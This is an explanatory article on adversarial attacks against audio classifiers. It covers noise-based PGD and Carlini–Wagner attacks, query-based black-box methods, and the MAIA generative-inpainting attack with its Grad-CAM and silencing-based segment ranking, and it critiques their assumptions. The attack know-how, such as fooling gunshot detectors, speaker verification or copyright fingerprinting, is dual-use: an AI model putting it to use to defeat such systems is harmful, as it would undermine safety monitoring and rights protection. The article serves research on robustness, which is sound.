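# Adversarial attacks on audio classifiers by generative inpainting and regeneration, with white-box and black-box access

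## How audio classifiers are fooled, and what the attacker may know

An audio classifier is a model that gives a recording a score for each label on a fixed list. The labels can be musical genres, instruments, speakers, or sound events such as a siren or a dog barking. An adversarial example is an input built so that the model gives a wrong answer while people hear no difference. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described such inputs for image classifiers in 2013, and for years most audio versions used the same method of computing a faint noise and adding it to the whole recording. A newer kind of attack cuts out a stretch of the recording and uses a generative model to fill the gap with new audio that fits what surrounds it, a technique called inpainting. In *MAIA*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the main example in music, the Music Adversarial Inpainting Attack, against a genre classifier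 and a system that recognises cover songs.

Music services use audio classifiers to tag tracks and to match a cover version to the song it covers. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani, 2026) lists speaker verification, acoustic scene analysis and sound-event detection as other uses. *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2022) adds surveillance and city safety.

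The consequences of fooling a classifier depend on what it is used for. Prinz and Flexer (2020), in *End-to-End Adversarial White Box Attacks on Music Instrument Classification*, wrote that attacks on music systems typically pose no security threat. They were concerned with validity, because if a change that hardly anyone can hear makes a network label an accordion as a gong, the network probably isn't recognizing the instrument. Copyright matching is an exception within music, and Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small perturbations got past industrial fingerprinting systems. Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*, considered moderation and alarm systems, where an attacker may want gunfire to be classified as something harmless, or a harmless sound to trigger a response.

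### From waveform to label

Our example is a classifier with ten genre labels and a 30-second clip of a blues recording. At 16,000 samples per second, the clip is a list of 480,000 numbers, which we call $x$. The settings here come from Prinz and Flexer's instrument classifier; many other systems differ mainly in the numerical values.

The first stage turns $x$ into a mel spectrogram, a picture of sound energy over time and frequency. It computes the energy at each frequency in a window of 2,048 samples, about an eighth of a second, then moves the window 512 samples along and repeats, around 940 times in all. It pools the frequencies into 100 bands between 40 Hz and 8 kHz, narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as people hear pitch. After conversion to decibels and some rescaling, the result is a grid of 100 rows and about 940 columns.

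The grid goes into a convolutional neural network. The network slides small filters over it, five cells by five or three by three, then slides more filters over the results, and ends with one raw number per label, called a logit. In Prinz and Flexer's network the last step averages over frequency but takes the maximum over time, so a short stretch can settle a label's logit by itself. Write $Z(x)_i$ for the logit of label $i$. A function called softmax turns the logits into scores that add up to one,

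$$F(x)_i=\frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}},$$

and the classifier's answer is the label with the highest score. Say the blues clip gets a logit of 4 for blues, 3 for jazz and 0 for each of the other eight genres. The scores are then about 0.66 for blues, 0.24 for jazz and 0.01 for each of the rest. An attacker who wants "jazz" has to close a gap of one logit.

Every one of these steps is differentiable, so each of the 480,000 samples has a slope, which gives how much the score for blues would change if that sample moved a little. Ordinary training software computes all the slopes, together called the gradient, in one pass. Prinz and Flexer built their spectrogram stage so that the gradient reaches the waveform itself. Some earlier attacks altered the spectrogram instead, which then had to be converted back into sound. Esmaeilpour and colleagues see no technical difficulty in that, since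 they treat spectrogram and waveform as convertible in both directions, but this can't be quite right for a mel spectrogram. The stage turns 480,000 numbers into about 94,000, so many waveforms share one spectrogram. Some altered spectrograms also match no possible sound, because neighbouring windows overlap and no recording can produce a loud column between two silent ones.

Some models, such as those for speaker verification or cover-song identification, return a list of numbers called an embedding instead of a label. A later step compares embeddings and treats close ones as the same speaker or the same song. The attacker tries to push a recording's embedding away from its true neighbours or towards the embedding of a chosen target.

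### What counts as success

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, here anything except blues, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the wrong label the attacker chose, such as jazz. The attack success rate is the share of attacked recordings on which the attack succeeds.

An attack's targeted and untargeted success rates can differ widely on the same audio. Bhattacharya and colleagues ran a quick one-step attack on a classifier of city soundscapes, aiming for a chosen wrong label on each clip. The attack produced the chosen label on 14.67% of the clips, while only 15.27% kept their original label. The other 70% or so received some third label, so they count as successes only in the untargeted rate.

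An attack's success rate also depends on which clips are counted. Prinz and Flexer's classifier labelled 83.5% of its 200 test clips correctly before any attack, so counting errors over all the clips would give a rate of 16.5% even without one. Liu and colleagues define their rate as the fraction of test samples that the target model misclassifies, which leaves unclear whether they excluded the clips it already got wrong.

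### Adding noise under a limit

The classic version of the problem caps the size of the change. Let $y$ be the true label, $f$ the classifier, and $L$ a loss that grows as the classifier's answer moves away from $y$. The attacker looks for a noise signal $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon .$$

The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of $\delta$, and $\varepsilon$ is the cap on that size. Researchers call a $\delta$ within the cap a norm-bounded perturbation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the norms in common use. $L_0$ counts how many samples change. $L_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it tracks the energy of the noise. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any one sample.

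Projected gradient descent, or PGD, goes at this directly:

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\big(x^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly computes the gradient, moves every sample by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and brings any sample that is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back within that limit (the projection $\Pi$). The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at similar losses. They took this as evidence that an attacker who has only gradients will rarely do much better, and PGD became a standard test.

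The Carlini–Wagner attack turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that does the job. For a target label $t$ it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x+\delta)_i-Z(x+\delta)_t,\;-\kappa\Big).$$

The second term is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. For the blues clip with jazz as the target, it starts at 1 and reaches 0 when jazz's logit equals the highest of the others. The parameter $\kappa$ sets how far above the others the attacker wants the target's logit to be. The constant $c$ weights this gap against the size of the noise, and the method searches for the smallest $c$ for which the attack still succeeds.

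Both attacks remain effective on recent classifiers, though unevenly. Bhattacharya and colleagues ran them as baselines, with these attack success rates:

| Target model and task | PGD, untargeted | PGD, targeted | Carlini–Wagner, untargeted | Carlini–Wagner, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Spectrogram Transformer, spoken commands | 45.65% | 12.63% | 77.60% | 66.22% |
| PANNs CNN14, urban sounds | 50.06% | 30.21% | 94.67% | 92.21% |
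| PANNs CNN14, city scenes | 92.21% | 77.27% | 99.84% | 96.65% |
| ECAPA-TDNN, speaker verification | 99.60% | 12.43% | 99.95% | 82.64% |

The results in the PGD columns are probably weaker than PGD can achieve. It ran for only ten steps, and each step was as large as the cap (both 0.01), so a sample could do little but move between a few values. Carlini–Wagner ran for fifty steps and was slow, taking about 13 seconds for a one-second spoken command.

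### Four levels of access

Everything so far assumes white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute all 480,000 slopes exactly with one backward pass. Few attackers of a real service have this access, but researchers study it because it shows how badly a model can fail. An attack with full information can find adversarial examples close to the original that a less informed attacker might miss.

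Take away the weights but leave the scores. The attacker can now submit audio and read off "blues 0.66, jazz 0.24", and each such submission is a query. Nudging one sample at a time would cost hundreds of thousands of queries for a single gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, estimate it more cheaply. They draw random noise patterns $u_1,\dots,u_n$, submit the input with each pattern added and then subtracted, and average the patterns according to how the score moved:

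$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[P(y\,|\,x+\sigma u_i)-P(y\,|\,x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i .$$

Here $P(y\,|\,x)$ is the score for the label of interest and $\sigma$ is the size of the nudge. The estimate $\hat g$ is rough, but it can directly replace the true gradient in PGD. An attacker can also search over a generator's settings by trial and error, without gradients, as MAIA's black-box version does.

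If the service returns only the word "blues", a small change to the clip almost always leaves that word unchanged, so the attacker has no slope to follow. Ilyas and colleagues start instead from an example of the target class and bring it gradually closer to the original while keeping the target label. In place of a score, they submit many noisy copies and measure how often the target label survives, which indicates how far the input is from the boundary. On a large image classifier, their targeted attack needed a median of 11,550 queries with scores for every class, 49,624 with the top label and its score, and 2.7 million with the top label alone. These counts are for images and may not hold for a 30-second clip, but the gap between full scores and labels alone is more than two hundredfold. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports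 that label-only attacks usually take up to tens of thousands of queries, most of them nearly identical, a pattern that a defender can look for.

At the last level, the attacker has no contact with the target model. The attacker builds the attack on a surrogate, a model they do have access to, and hopes that what fools the surrogate also fools the target. In the query-free setting defined by Torp and colleagues, the attacker cannot use any answer from the target to construct, select or refine the attack, so making twenty candidates and keeping whichever one fooled the target does not qualify. Torp and colleagues use public audio encoders as surrogates, which many otherwise separate systems reuse.

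"Black-box" covers any level of access below white-box, and authors use it for different parts of that range. In Ilyas and colleagues' basic black-box setting, the attacker sees a probability for every class. Esmaeilpour and colleagues give the attacker only a predicted label. Two black-box success rates may therefore come from attackers who received quite different amounts of information from the target.

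### The first attacks on audio

The first adversarial attacks on music classifiers targeted genre classification. In 2015, Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen published targeted white-box attacks that treated spectrogram frames as images. Prinz and Flexer report that these attacks cut one classifier's accuracy from 0.490 to 0.117, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 23 dB between the music and the added noise.

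Attacks on speech recognition came next. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked DeepSpeech, an open speech-to-text network, with full access to its weights. They chose ten wrong transcriptions for each of 100 speech recordings and made the network produce every one exactly, letter for letter. On average, the peak of the added noise was 31 dB below the peak of the speech, or about 3% of its amplitude. They also made the network transcribe sentences from five-second clips of classical music with no speech, but this required louder noise, 20 dB below the music. Generating one example took about an hour on a single graphics card.

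Prinz and Flexer brought waveform attacks to music two years later, with a 12-way classifier of instruments and singing voices. They deliberately chose a hard case, since a single instrument masks less noise than a full band. PGD cut accuracy from 0.835 to 0.171 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, and a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack cut it to 0.201 at 44 dB. At these ratios, the noise has about a hundredth of the music's amplitude or less. The fast gradient sign method did far worse, and its noise had to be louder than the music. These figures favour the attacks because Prinz and Flexer searched over attack settings and reported the quietest ones that fooled the classifier on at least 150 of 200 clips. When they raised the requirement to 180 clips, PGD's ratio fell to 16 dB, at which anyone can hear the noise, while Carlini–Wagner's stayed at 43 dB.

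In the paper's control test, random white noise at about the same loudness as the targeted attacks left accuracy at 0.79. This suggests that the classifier copes well with faint noise in general but fails when the noise is computed to fool it.

### Why researchers turned to regeneration

Noise computed to fool a classifier can still be audible. Prinz and Flexer describe their best examples as either hardly perceptible or audible as a faint high-frequency hiss. Shaping the noise so that louder sounds mask it makes it harder to hear but does not always hide it. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, did this for speech attacks built to survive playback in a room, and listeners comparing an altered clip with the clean one still judged them different 71% of the time. Liu and colleagues also object that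 added noise makes no use of the structure of music. A guitar line could continue with many plausible notes, but a method that only adds noise to the existing notes cannot use these alternatives.

The cap is also a poor measure of what people hear. Nobody will notice if a recording is delayed by half a millisecond, or eight samples, but the delay inverts a 1,000 Hz tone, so subtracting the original leaves a "noise" with twice the tone's amplitude. Everybody hears a sharp click, yet it changes only a handful of samples and barely moves the $L_2$ norm. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same case with images, where a slight rotation is almost invisible but numerically huge, while erasing a few important edges is a small numerical change that alters what people see. The researchers who set up the problem knew about this limitation.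 Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric matches human similarity perfectly, and Mądry and colleagues called for richer notions of it. Checking the metrics against human hearing is slow because it requires many listening judgments. For *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025), 200 volunteers rated 18,000 pairs of original and perturbed clips.

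The alternative is to drop the cap on the size of the noise. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, define an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic input that people label one way and the classifier labels another. This definition includes every norm-bounded adversarial example and many other inputs. To find those others, they trained an image generator and searched for outputs that the classifier got wrong. They did this by varying the generator's latent variable, a short list of numbers that determines which image it produces. One of their targets was a classifier of handwritten digits with a mathematical guarantee that no noise under the cap could fool it on more than 5.8% of images. Song and colleagues generated new digits that it misread, and in 88.8% of them most human labellers still saw the intended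 digit. They point out that this does not break the guarantee, which does not cover digits generated from scratch, but it does mean that the guarantee cannot protect a defender against this attack.

Without a cap on the size of the change, an attacker has to show that the true label has stayed the same. Older attacks could assume this, because a faint enough hiss cannot turn blues into jazz. Song and colleagues asked five people about each image and took the majority answer. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with a stricter rule, under which an attack on a bird-or-bicycle classifier counts only if every human judge agrees on what the picture shows. In audio, Torp and colleagues set the limit according to what the attacker needs to keep. An attacker who must deliver one particular recording has a reason to stay close to it, but one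 who needs only a gunshot can use any gunshot, since "a different gunshot can be a perfectly ordinary gunshot". In that case, a cap around one waveform needlessly restricts the attacker's options.

Inpainting falls in between. Suppose a generator replaces three seconds of the blues clip. The other 27 seconds stay the same, and the samples within the gap can change completely, provided the result fits the music on either side. This attack does very badly when measured by signal-to-noise ratio. If the clip is equally loud throughout and the new audio is as loud as the old but otherwise unrelated to it, the ratio is about 7 dB, against 40 or more for Prinz and Flexer's best noise. That is roughly two thousand times as much altered energy, yet the clip may sound natural. It is harder to decide whether the result still counts as the same clip than it is for a gunshot or a handwritten digit. A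 few new notes will not change the genre, and a listener who has never heard the recording may notice nothing, though the guitarist who played it would notice at once.

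## Finding the segments a classifier relies on

An attacker who uses inpainting has to choose which parts of a clip to replace. Replacing all 30 seconds would leave nothing of the original recording, while replacing half a second would keep nearly all of it but might not change the label. In MAIA, Liu and colleagues rank the parts of the clip by how strongly the classifier's output depends on them, then inpaint the highest-ranked ones. They use different ranking methods for white-box and black-box access.

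### Importance from gradients

With white-box access, MAIA uses Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). Selvaraju and colleagues introduced this method for images in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It uses the gradients flowing into a network's last convolutional layer to draw a coarse map of the regions that matter for a label. For music, MAIA applies it to the mel spectrogram instead of an image.

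A convolutional layer produces a stack of grids called feature maps, one per channel. Each channel responds to some pattern that the network has learned, perhaps a bent note, perhaps nothing a musician would have a name for. Each cell of its grid holds the strength of that pattern at one time and frequency. Write $F_k(u,v)$ for the value of channel $k$ at time position $u$ and frequency position $v$, and $Z_c$ for the logit of label $c$, here blues. The attacker runs the clip through the network, computes the gradient of $Z_c$ with respect to every cell, and averages it over the $N$ cells of each channel:

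$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial Z_c}{\partial F_k(u,v)} .$$

This gives each channel a single weight, positive if the pattern tends to raise the blues logit and negative if it tends to lower it. The attacker then adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets every negative total to zero, which is what the function ReLU does:

$$M_c(u,v)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c\,F_k(u,v)\Big).$$

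For example, a layer might have two channels, four time positions and one frequency row. If the gradients in channel 1 are 0.2, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, its weight is their mean, 0.5. If channel 2 has a weight of −1, and the values are 0, 2, 6, 2 in channel 1 and 2, 0, 1, 0 in channel 2, the weighted sums are −2, 1, 2, 1. Setting the negative sum to zero gives the map 0, 1, 2, 1. The attacker stretches the map back to the size of the spectrogram and either rescales it to run from 0 to 1 or keeps the top $p$% of time-frequency bins. Keeping the top quarter here would leave only the third position. Liu and colleagues don't report the value of $p$ they used.

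The two formulas discard information that an attacker might want. A channel whose gradient is +1 in half the cells and −1 in the other half gets a weight of zero and adds nothing to the map, although the logit depends on it in every cell. pytorch-grad-cam's *Advanced Explainable AI for computer vision*, the guide to a software library that Liu and colleagues cite, lists a variant called HiResCAM that avoids this cancellation by multiplying gradients and values cell by cell. ReLU removes the positions where the sound already lowers the blues logit, like the first position in the toy layer. Strengthening the sound at those positions would also lower the logit.

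The map also reflects only the blues logit. In our example clip, the predicted label depends on the gap between the blues and jazz logits, which is one. A passage that adds two to both logits would look important on the map, but removing it would not change the gap.

### A transformer layer in place of feature maps

Liu and colleagues describe Grad-CAM for convolutional layers, but the layer they name in their experiments is `model.layers[-1].blocks[-1].norm1`, a normalisation layer in a transformer-style block. A transformer cuts the spectrogram into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Its blocks then use attention to add a weighted blend of other tokens to each token.

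The formulas still apply to tokens once the tokens are rearranged into a grid. pytorch-grad-cam's *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models* describes an image transformer with 145 tokens. One is a class token, which gathers information for the final label and belongs to no patch, so the user drops it and arranges the other 144 back into a 12 by 12 grid. Each token's features then serve as the channels.

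The map is harder to interpret for a transformer than for a convolutional network. In a convolutional network with small filters, a cell depends on a limited area of the spectrogram around it. By the last block of a transformer, attention has mixed the tokens many times, and the token for second 7 may carry information from second 2. A bright spot at second 7 therefore shows where the network holds useful information, which may not be where the sound occurred. Convolutional feature maps have also often been through ReLU and contain no negative values, while a transformer's normalisation layer gives each token a standard spread of values on both sides of zero. As a result, a transformer channel with a negative weight adds to the map wherever its own value is negative, and differences in overall strength between tokens largely disappear.

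In a transformer block, `norm1` usually comes first, before attention, as it does in MMPretrain's Swin Transformer code. Its output in the final block is then the input to the last attention step, which doesn't fit Liu and colleagues' description of it as the block's "complete, stabilized feature representation". There is still a good reason to choose this layer in a model that reads its label from a class token: after the last attention step, the other tokens can no longer affect the score, so their gradients are zero and a map computed there would be blank.

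It is also unclear which model the layer belongs to. pytorch-grad-cam lists this exact path for the Swin Transformer, an image model, and neither of MAIA's targets is a Swin Transformer. The genre classifier comes from *Low-Resource Music Genre Classification with Cross-Modal Neural Model Reprogramming* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2022), which adapted a frozen Audio Spectrogram Transformer, a general sound classifier, by training a small extra network around it. The accuracy of 0.828 that Liu and colleagues report before any attack is for this version. The cover-song target is the system from *CoverHunter* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), built from Conformer blocks, which combine attention with convolution.

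Both target models complicate the map. The genre classifier processes ten seconds at a time and averages its scores over the segments, so a 30-second clip yields three maps. If the attacker rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, the brightest bin of a segment that hardly matters gets the same value as the brightest bin of the decisive one. Hung and colleagues also added a trained connection from the middle of the network to the classifier at the end, and a map computed at the last block misses whatever passes through that connection. In CoverHunter, the positions in the Conformer blocks represent moments 0.16 seconds apart, with no frequency axis. CoverHunter outputs an embedding, so there is no class score to differentiate, and Liu and colleagues don't say what they used instead.

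Even a correctly computed map may change while the label stays the same. In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) took 100 recordings from a collection of real and synthetic songs and computed faint noise to change the explanation of a classifier's answer without changing the answer. They penalised any noise that the music would not mask. Of the three detectors they tested, the Audio Spectrogram Transformer had the most easily shifted maps, with a median audio quality score of 4.64 out of 5 on one automatic measure. The convolutional detector's maps were nearly as easy to shift, and those of a transformer designed for long songs were much harder. The shifts are summarised as ranks, so it is hard to tell how far the bright regions moved, and moving them took deliberately computed noise. Still, two clips that should sound nearly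 alike and get the same label can have quite different "critical" regions, which is a problem for an attack that computes the map on the clean clip and never updates it.

### Silencing one chunk at a time

An attacker with only query access can find the segments a classifier relies on by removing parts of the clip and querying the classifier with what remains. MAIA's black-box method divides the clip into chunks, for example half a second long, and submits one copy of the clip per chunk, with that chunk silenced. An abrupt jump to zero would produce a click, so Liu and colleagues fade the sound out and back in using a Tukey window, which is flat in the middle and tapers at the ends. With their setting of 0.1, the tapers take up a tenth of the chunk, or 25 milliseconds at each end of a half-second chunk.

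Let $\tilde{x}_{-C}$ be the clip with chunk $C$ silenced, $M$ the target model and $L$ the loss for the true label $y$. The importance of the chunk is

$$\mathcal{I}(C)=\frac{L\big(M(\tilde{x}_{-C}),y\big)-L\big(M(x),y\big)}{\text{duration}(C)} ,$$

the rise in loss per second of silence. The method then splits the chunk with the highest importance into smaller ones, silences each of those in turn, puts them into the ranking in place of their parent, and repeats. After a number of rounds, the attacker takes the top few segments and inpaints them.

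This needs a classifier that returns scores. With labels alone, nearly every chunk would get an importance of zero.

Testing the 30-second clip's 60 chunks takes 60 queries, plus one for the untouched clip. Four rounds that each split one chunk into five add 20 more, for a total of 81. Suppose the untouched clip has a loss of 0.42. Silencing chunk A (at 11.5 seconds) raises the loss to 0.92, silencing chunk B (at 20 seconds) raises it to 0.87, and silencing chunk C (at 4 seconds) raises it to 0.72. Silencing any other chunk leaves it at 0.60 or below. Dividing each rise by the chunk length, half a second, gives 1.00 for A, 0.90 for B and 0.60 for C.

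The method splits A. Its five pieces, each a tenth of a second long, raise the loss by 0.08, 0.07, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04, so the best of them has an importance of 0.80 and B takes the lead. In round two, the middle piece of B turns out to raise the loss by 0.30 by itself, which gives it an importance of 3.00. The last two rounds dig further into that piece:

| Stage | Queries so far | First | Second | Third |
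|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 61 | A (500 ms): 1.00 | B (500 ms): 0.90 | C (500 ms): 0.60 |
| Split A | 66 | B (500 ms): 0.90 | piece of A (100 ms): 0.80 | piece of A (100 ms): 0.70 |
| Split B | 71 | piece of B (100 ms): 3.00 | piece of A (100 ms): 0.80 | piece of A (100 ms): 0.70 |
| Split the top piece of B | 76 | piece of B (20 ms): 5.00 | piece of B (20 ms): 4.00 | piece of B (20 ms): 1.00 |
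| Split it again | 81 | piece of B (4 ms): 7.50 | piece of B (4 ms): 5.00 | piece of B (20 ms): 4.00 |

An attacker who now takes the top three segments gets 28 milliseconds of audio, all from the same tenth of a second. Chunk A is no longer among them, even though removing it did more damage than removing any other half-second of the clip.

I chose these numbers, but the tendency comes from the formula. If the effects of the pieces add up to the effect of the whole chunk, their average importance equals that of the chunk, so at least one piece scores as high as the chunk did. That piece ranks first, and the search never leaves the chunk it started with. The search moves elsewhere only when the separate effects of the pieces add up to less than the effect of the whole chunk, as happened with A. Four rounds inside a single half-second would end with pieces of 0.8 milliseconds, about 13 samples.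 GACELA, the music-inpainting network that MAIA uses, is designed for gaps of hundreds of milliseconds or more, so an attacker would have to stop early or merge neighbouring pieces. Liu and colleagues stop at "a desired level of granularity" or when the queries run out, but they don't give the level, the number of pieces per split or the number of segments they keep.

Their experiments cap the black-box attack at 1,000 queries. If the cap covers the importance analysis, our example leaves 919 queries for searching for ways to fill the gaps. Longer recordings need more queries for the analysis. A four-minute song in half-second chunks needs 481 before the first split, nearly half the cap, whereas Grad-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass per stretch of audio the model takes in.

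### What silencing misses

Half a second of digital silence in the middle of a guitar solo is unusual, and the classifier may react to the gap as much as to the missing notes. Silencing every chunk in the same way cancels some of this effect in the ranking, but probably not all of it, because silencing a loud passage changes the recording more than silencing a pause.

*Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening* (Mishra, Benetos and colleagues, 2020) tested how much the choice of filling for blanked-out segments affects their ranking. It used SoundLIME, an audio version of LIME, which blanks out random combinations of segments, fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs, and ranks the segments by weight. The test explained a singing-voice detector's outputs on eight short excerpts of music with five fillings, including zeros, noise and the excerpt's average value. The three top-ranked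 segments out of ten showed little overlap from one filling to the next. In a further test against known answers, the average value worked best for segments in time. MAIA uses only silence, so nobody knows whether a different filling would change its ranking.

Kelly and Chockler (2026), in *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues*, take the opposite view, regarding removal as a natural neutral value in audio that is less likely to produce an abnormal input than a blanked-out patch in an image. But they remove frequencies from the whole clip, which thins out the sound without interrupting it, so their argument is much weaker for removing all the sound from a stretch of the clip.

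A chunk's measured importance also depends on the other chunks. If the same riff occurs twice, silencing either copy leaves the other, so both look unimportant even though the label may depend on having one of them. Prinz and Flexer's instrument classifier would behave this way because it takes the maximum over time. If a label's value peaks at 4.0 at one moment and 3.9 at another, silencing the first moment lowers the label's score by only 0.1. CoverHunter has a similar difficulty at a larger scale. It cuts songs into 45-second chunks and judges a match by the closest pair, so if that pair becomes less similar, another pair can determine the result. Testing every pair of half-second chunks in a 30-second clip would reveal some of these cases, but the 1,770 pairs exceed MAIA's whole query budget.

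Silencing a chunk removes all its frequencies at once, so the method can find the half-second that matters but can't tell whether the bass or the cymbals matter in it. Kelly and Chockler's tool, FreqReX, searches by frequency instead, using only queries to the model. It first takes the Fourier transform of the whole clip, which describes the clip as a sum of steady tones. It then splits the frequencies into groups, queries the model on combinations of them, subdivides the groups that matter, and ranks the frequencies. Finally, it adds frequencies back in order of rank until it has a small set that is enough for the original label. Kelly and Chockler call the set necessary if removing it from the full recording also changes the label. In one of their examples, removing the necessary set from a blues clip changes its label to hip-hop.

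Kelly and Chockler tried this mainly on classifiers for GTZAN, a collection of 1,000 thirty-second clips in ten genres that MAIA also uses. Altering one frequency out of about 240,000 changed the label for 58% of inputs, and altering five changed it for 78%. These alterations are larger than the counts suggest, because one frequency of a whole-clip transform is a tone that lasts 30 seconds, and the search starts with the largest permitted change to it before looking for smaller ones. A version that altered the frequencies only in selected short windows still changed the label for 62% of inputs, and Kelly and Chockler report that those changes could be too small to hear. Frequency is therefore a serious omission from MAIA's black-box analysis. However, MAIA could make only limited use of frequency information, because its generator, GACELA, fills a gap in time across all frequencies. MAIA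 has to convert even the frequency detail in the white-box map into a stretch of time before inpainting starts.

### Important parts and vulnerable parts

MAIA assumes that the parts a classifier relies on are also the best parts to attack, but this may not be true. Suppose a clip has two segments, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ measure how blues-like each one sounds, with negative values for jazz-like. Suppose also that the classifier computes the blues logit minus the jazz logit as $s_1+3s_2$. If $s_1=4$ and $s_2=0.5$, the gap is 5.5 in favour of blues. Silencing a segment sets its score to zero. This cuts the gap by 4 for the first segment and by only 1.5 for the second, so the first is more important.

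Suppose the attacker now inpaints one of the segments. Any filling that fits the first must have a value between 3 and 5, while the second, perhaps a loose bridge between phrases, could plausibly take any value from −2 to 2. The best filling for the first segment lowers the gap to 4.5. The best filling for the second lowers it to −2, which changes the label to jazz. Importance doesn't predict this difference because it measures what the present sound contributes, and an attack depends on how far a new sound could move the output, given both the classifier and the generator.

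In *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations*, Hoedt, Praher and colleagues (2022) made adversarial examples first, then tested whether an explanation method could find the changes responsible. Their audio target was a singing-voice detector that works on excerpts of about 1.6 seconds. They attacked it with a version of the Carlini–Wagner method that could add noise anywhere in the excerpt, and used LIME to explain the new, wrong answer in terms of 20 rectangles of the spectrogram. Then they added to the clean excerpt only the noise that fell in LIME's top three rectangles.

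The noise in the rectangles LIME picked changed the label from singing to no singing in 32% of cases and from no singing to singing in 41%. If those rectangles explained the wrong answer, their noise should have been enough to reproduce it. Picking the rectangles with the most noise energy changed the label more often for almost every number of rectangles, and LIME needed nearly all 20 to change it in close to 100% of cases. When Hoedt and colleagues built cases in which noise in a single rectangle was enough to flip the label, LIME identified that rectangle less than half the time.

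This is evidence against LIME, and it weakens the assumption behind MAIA but does not refute it. Hoedt and colleagues explained the classifier's answer on the attacked audio, while MAIA explains its answer on the clean clip. They did not test Grad-CAM or silencing segments one at a time, and noise can help an attack in places where no plausible music would. Explanations also did somewhat better on images, where every method at least matched the noise-energy baseline. Someone planning an attack from scratch can't use that baseline, because measuring it requires a finished attack.

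The best evidence that choosing where to attack a recording helps comes from Yao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetric Saliency-based Adversarial Attack To Speaker Identification*. They trained a network that produces noise for a speech recording and a mask that sets how much of it to apply at each sample. Against a system with 1,211 enrolled speakers, the mask raised the rate at which the system named the chosen wrong speaker from 95.1% to 97.3%. It also raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 35.62 to 39.07 dB, cutting the noise energy by more than half. On a task where the system could also reject a voice as unknown, the mask raised the success rate from 96.7% to 98.0% and the signal-to-noise ratio from 37.1 to 39.2 dB.

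But Yao and colleagues train their mask's weights along with the attack, so the mask can select whatever places help the attack, whether or not they explain the clean answer. This is close to what the two-segment example requires, but MAIA's ranking does something different. The direct test of MAIA's ranking would be to inpaint random segments of the same total length and compare the attack success rates. Liu and colleagues don't report this test. Their attack beats noise added to the whole clip, but that comparison varies both the location and the kind of change, so the generator could account for the entire improvement.

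### The cost of a local change

Keeping a change inside a short window usually makes an attack less successful. Su, Jin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth* for sound-event detection, where a model marks which sounds are present in each short frame of a recording. Their attacker has white-box access and tries to insert or delete one event, such as a dog bark, within a three-second window. They define the attack success rate as the share of frames in the window that change as intended, so it isn't comparable with rates that count whole clips. They also report the share of frame labels outside the target region that change by accident.

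Su and colleagues tested 1,000 recordings on two detectors, an older convolutional and recurrent network called CRNN and a transformer called ATST-SED. The global attack is a Carlini–Wagner attack that adds noise to the whole recording. An earlier method called FAAG and their own Mirage and Mute attack add noise only in the window.

| Target model | Attack | Attack success rate | Accidental changes | Signal-to-noise ratio |
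|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN | Carlini–Wagner, global | 91.30% | 12.23% | 12.96 dB |
| CRNN | FAAG, local | 76.65% | 2.13% | 19.42 dB |
| CRNN | Mirage and Mute, local | 81.81% | 5.18% | 20.16 dB |
| ATST-SED | Carlini–Wagner, global | 99.11% | 3.57% | 9.32 dB |
| ATST-SED | FAAG, local | 50.86% | 0.52% | 13.55 dB |
| ATST-SED | Mirage and Mute, local | 91.77% | 0.67% | 13.55 dB |

On ATST-SED, the two local attacks have the same signal-to-noise ratio, but one succeeds on about half the frames and the other on more than nine in ten. How the attacker computes a local change can evidently matter more than keeping it local. Su and colleagues' method optimises the frames inside the window and adds a separate penalty for changing the output elsewhere, but it still trails the global attack by 9.5 percentage points on CRNN and 7.3 on ATST-SED.

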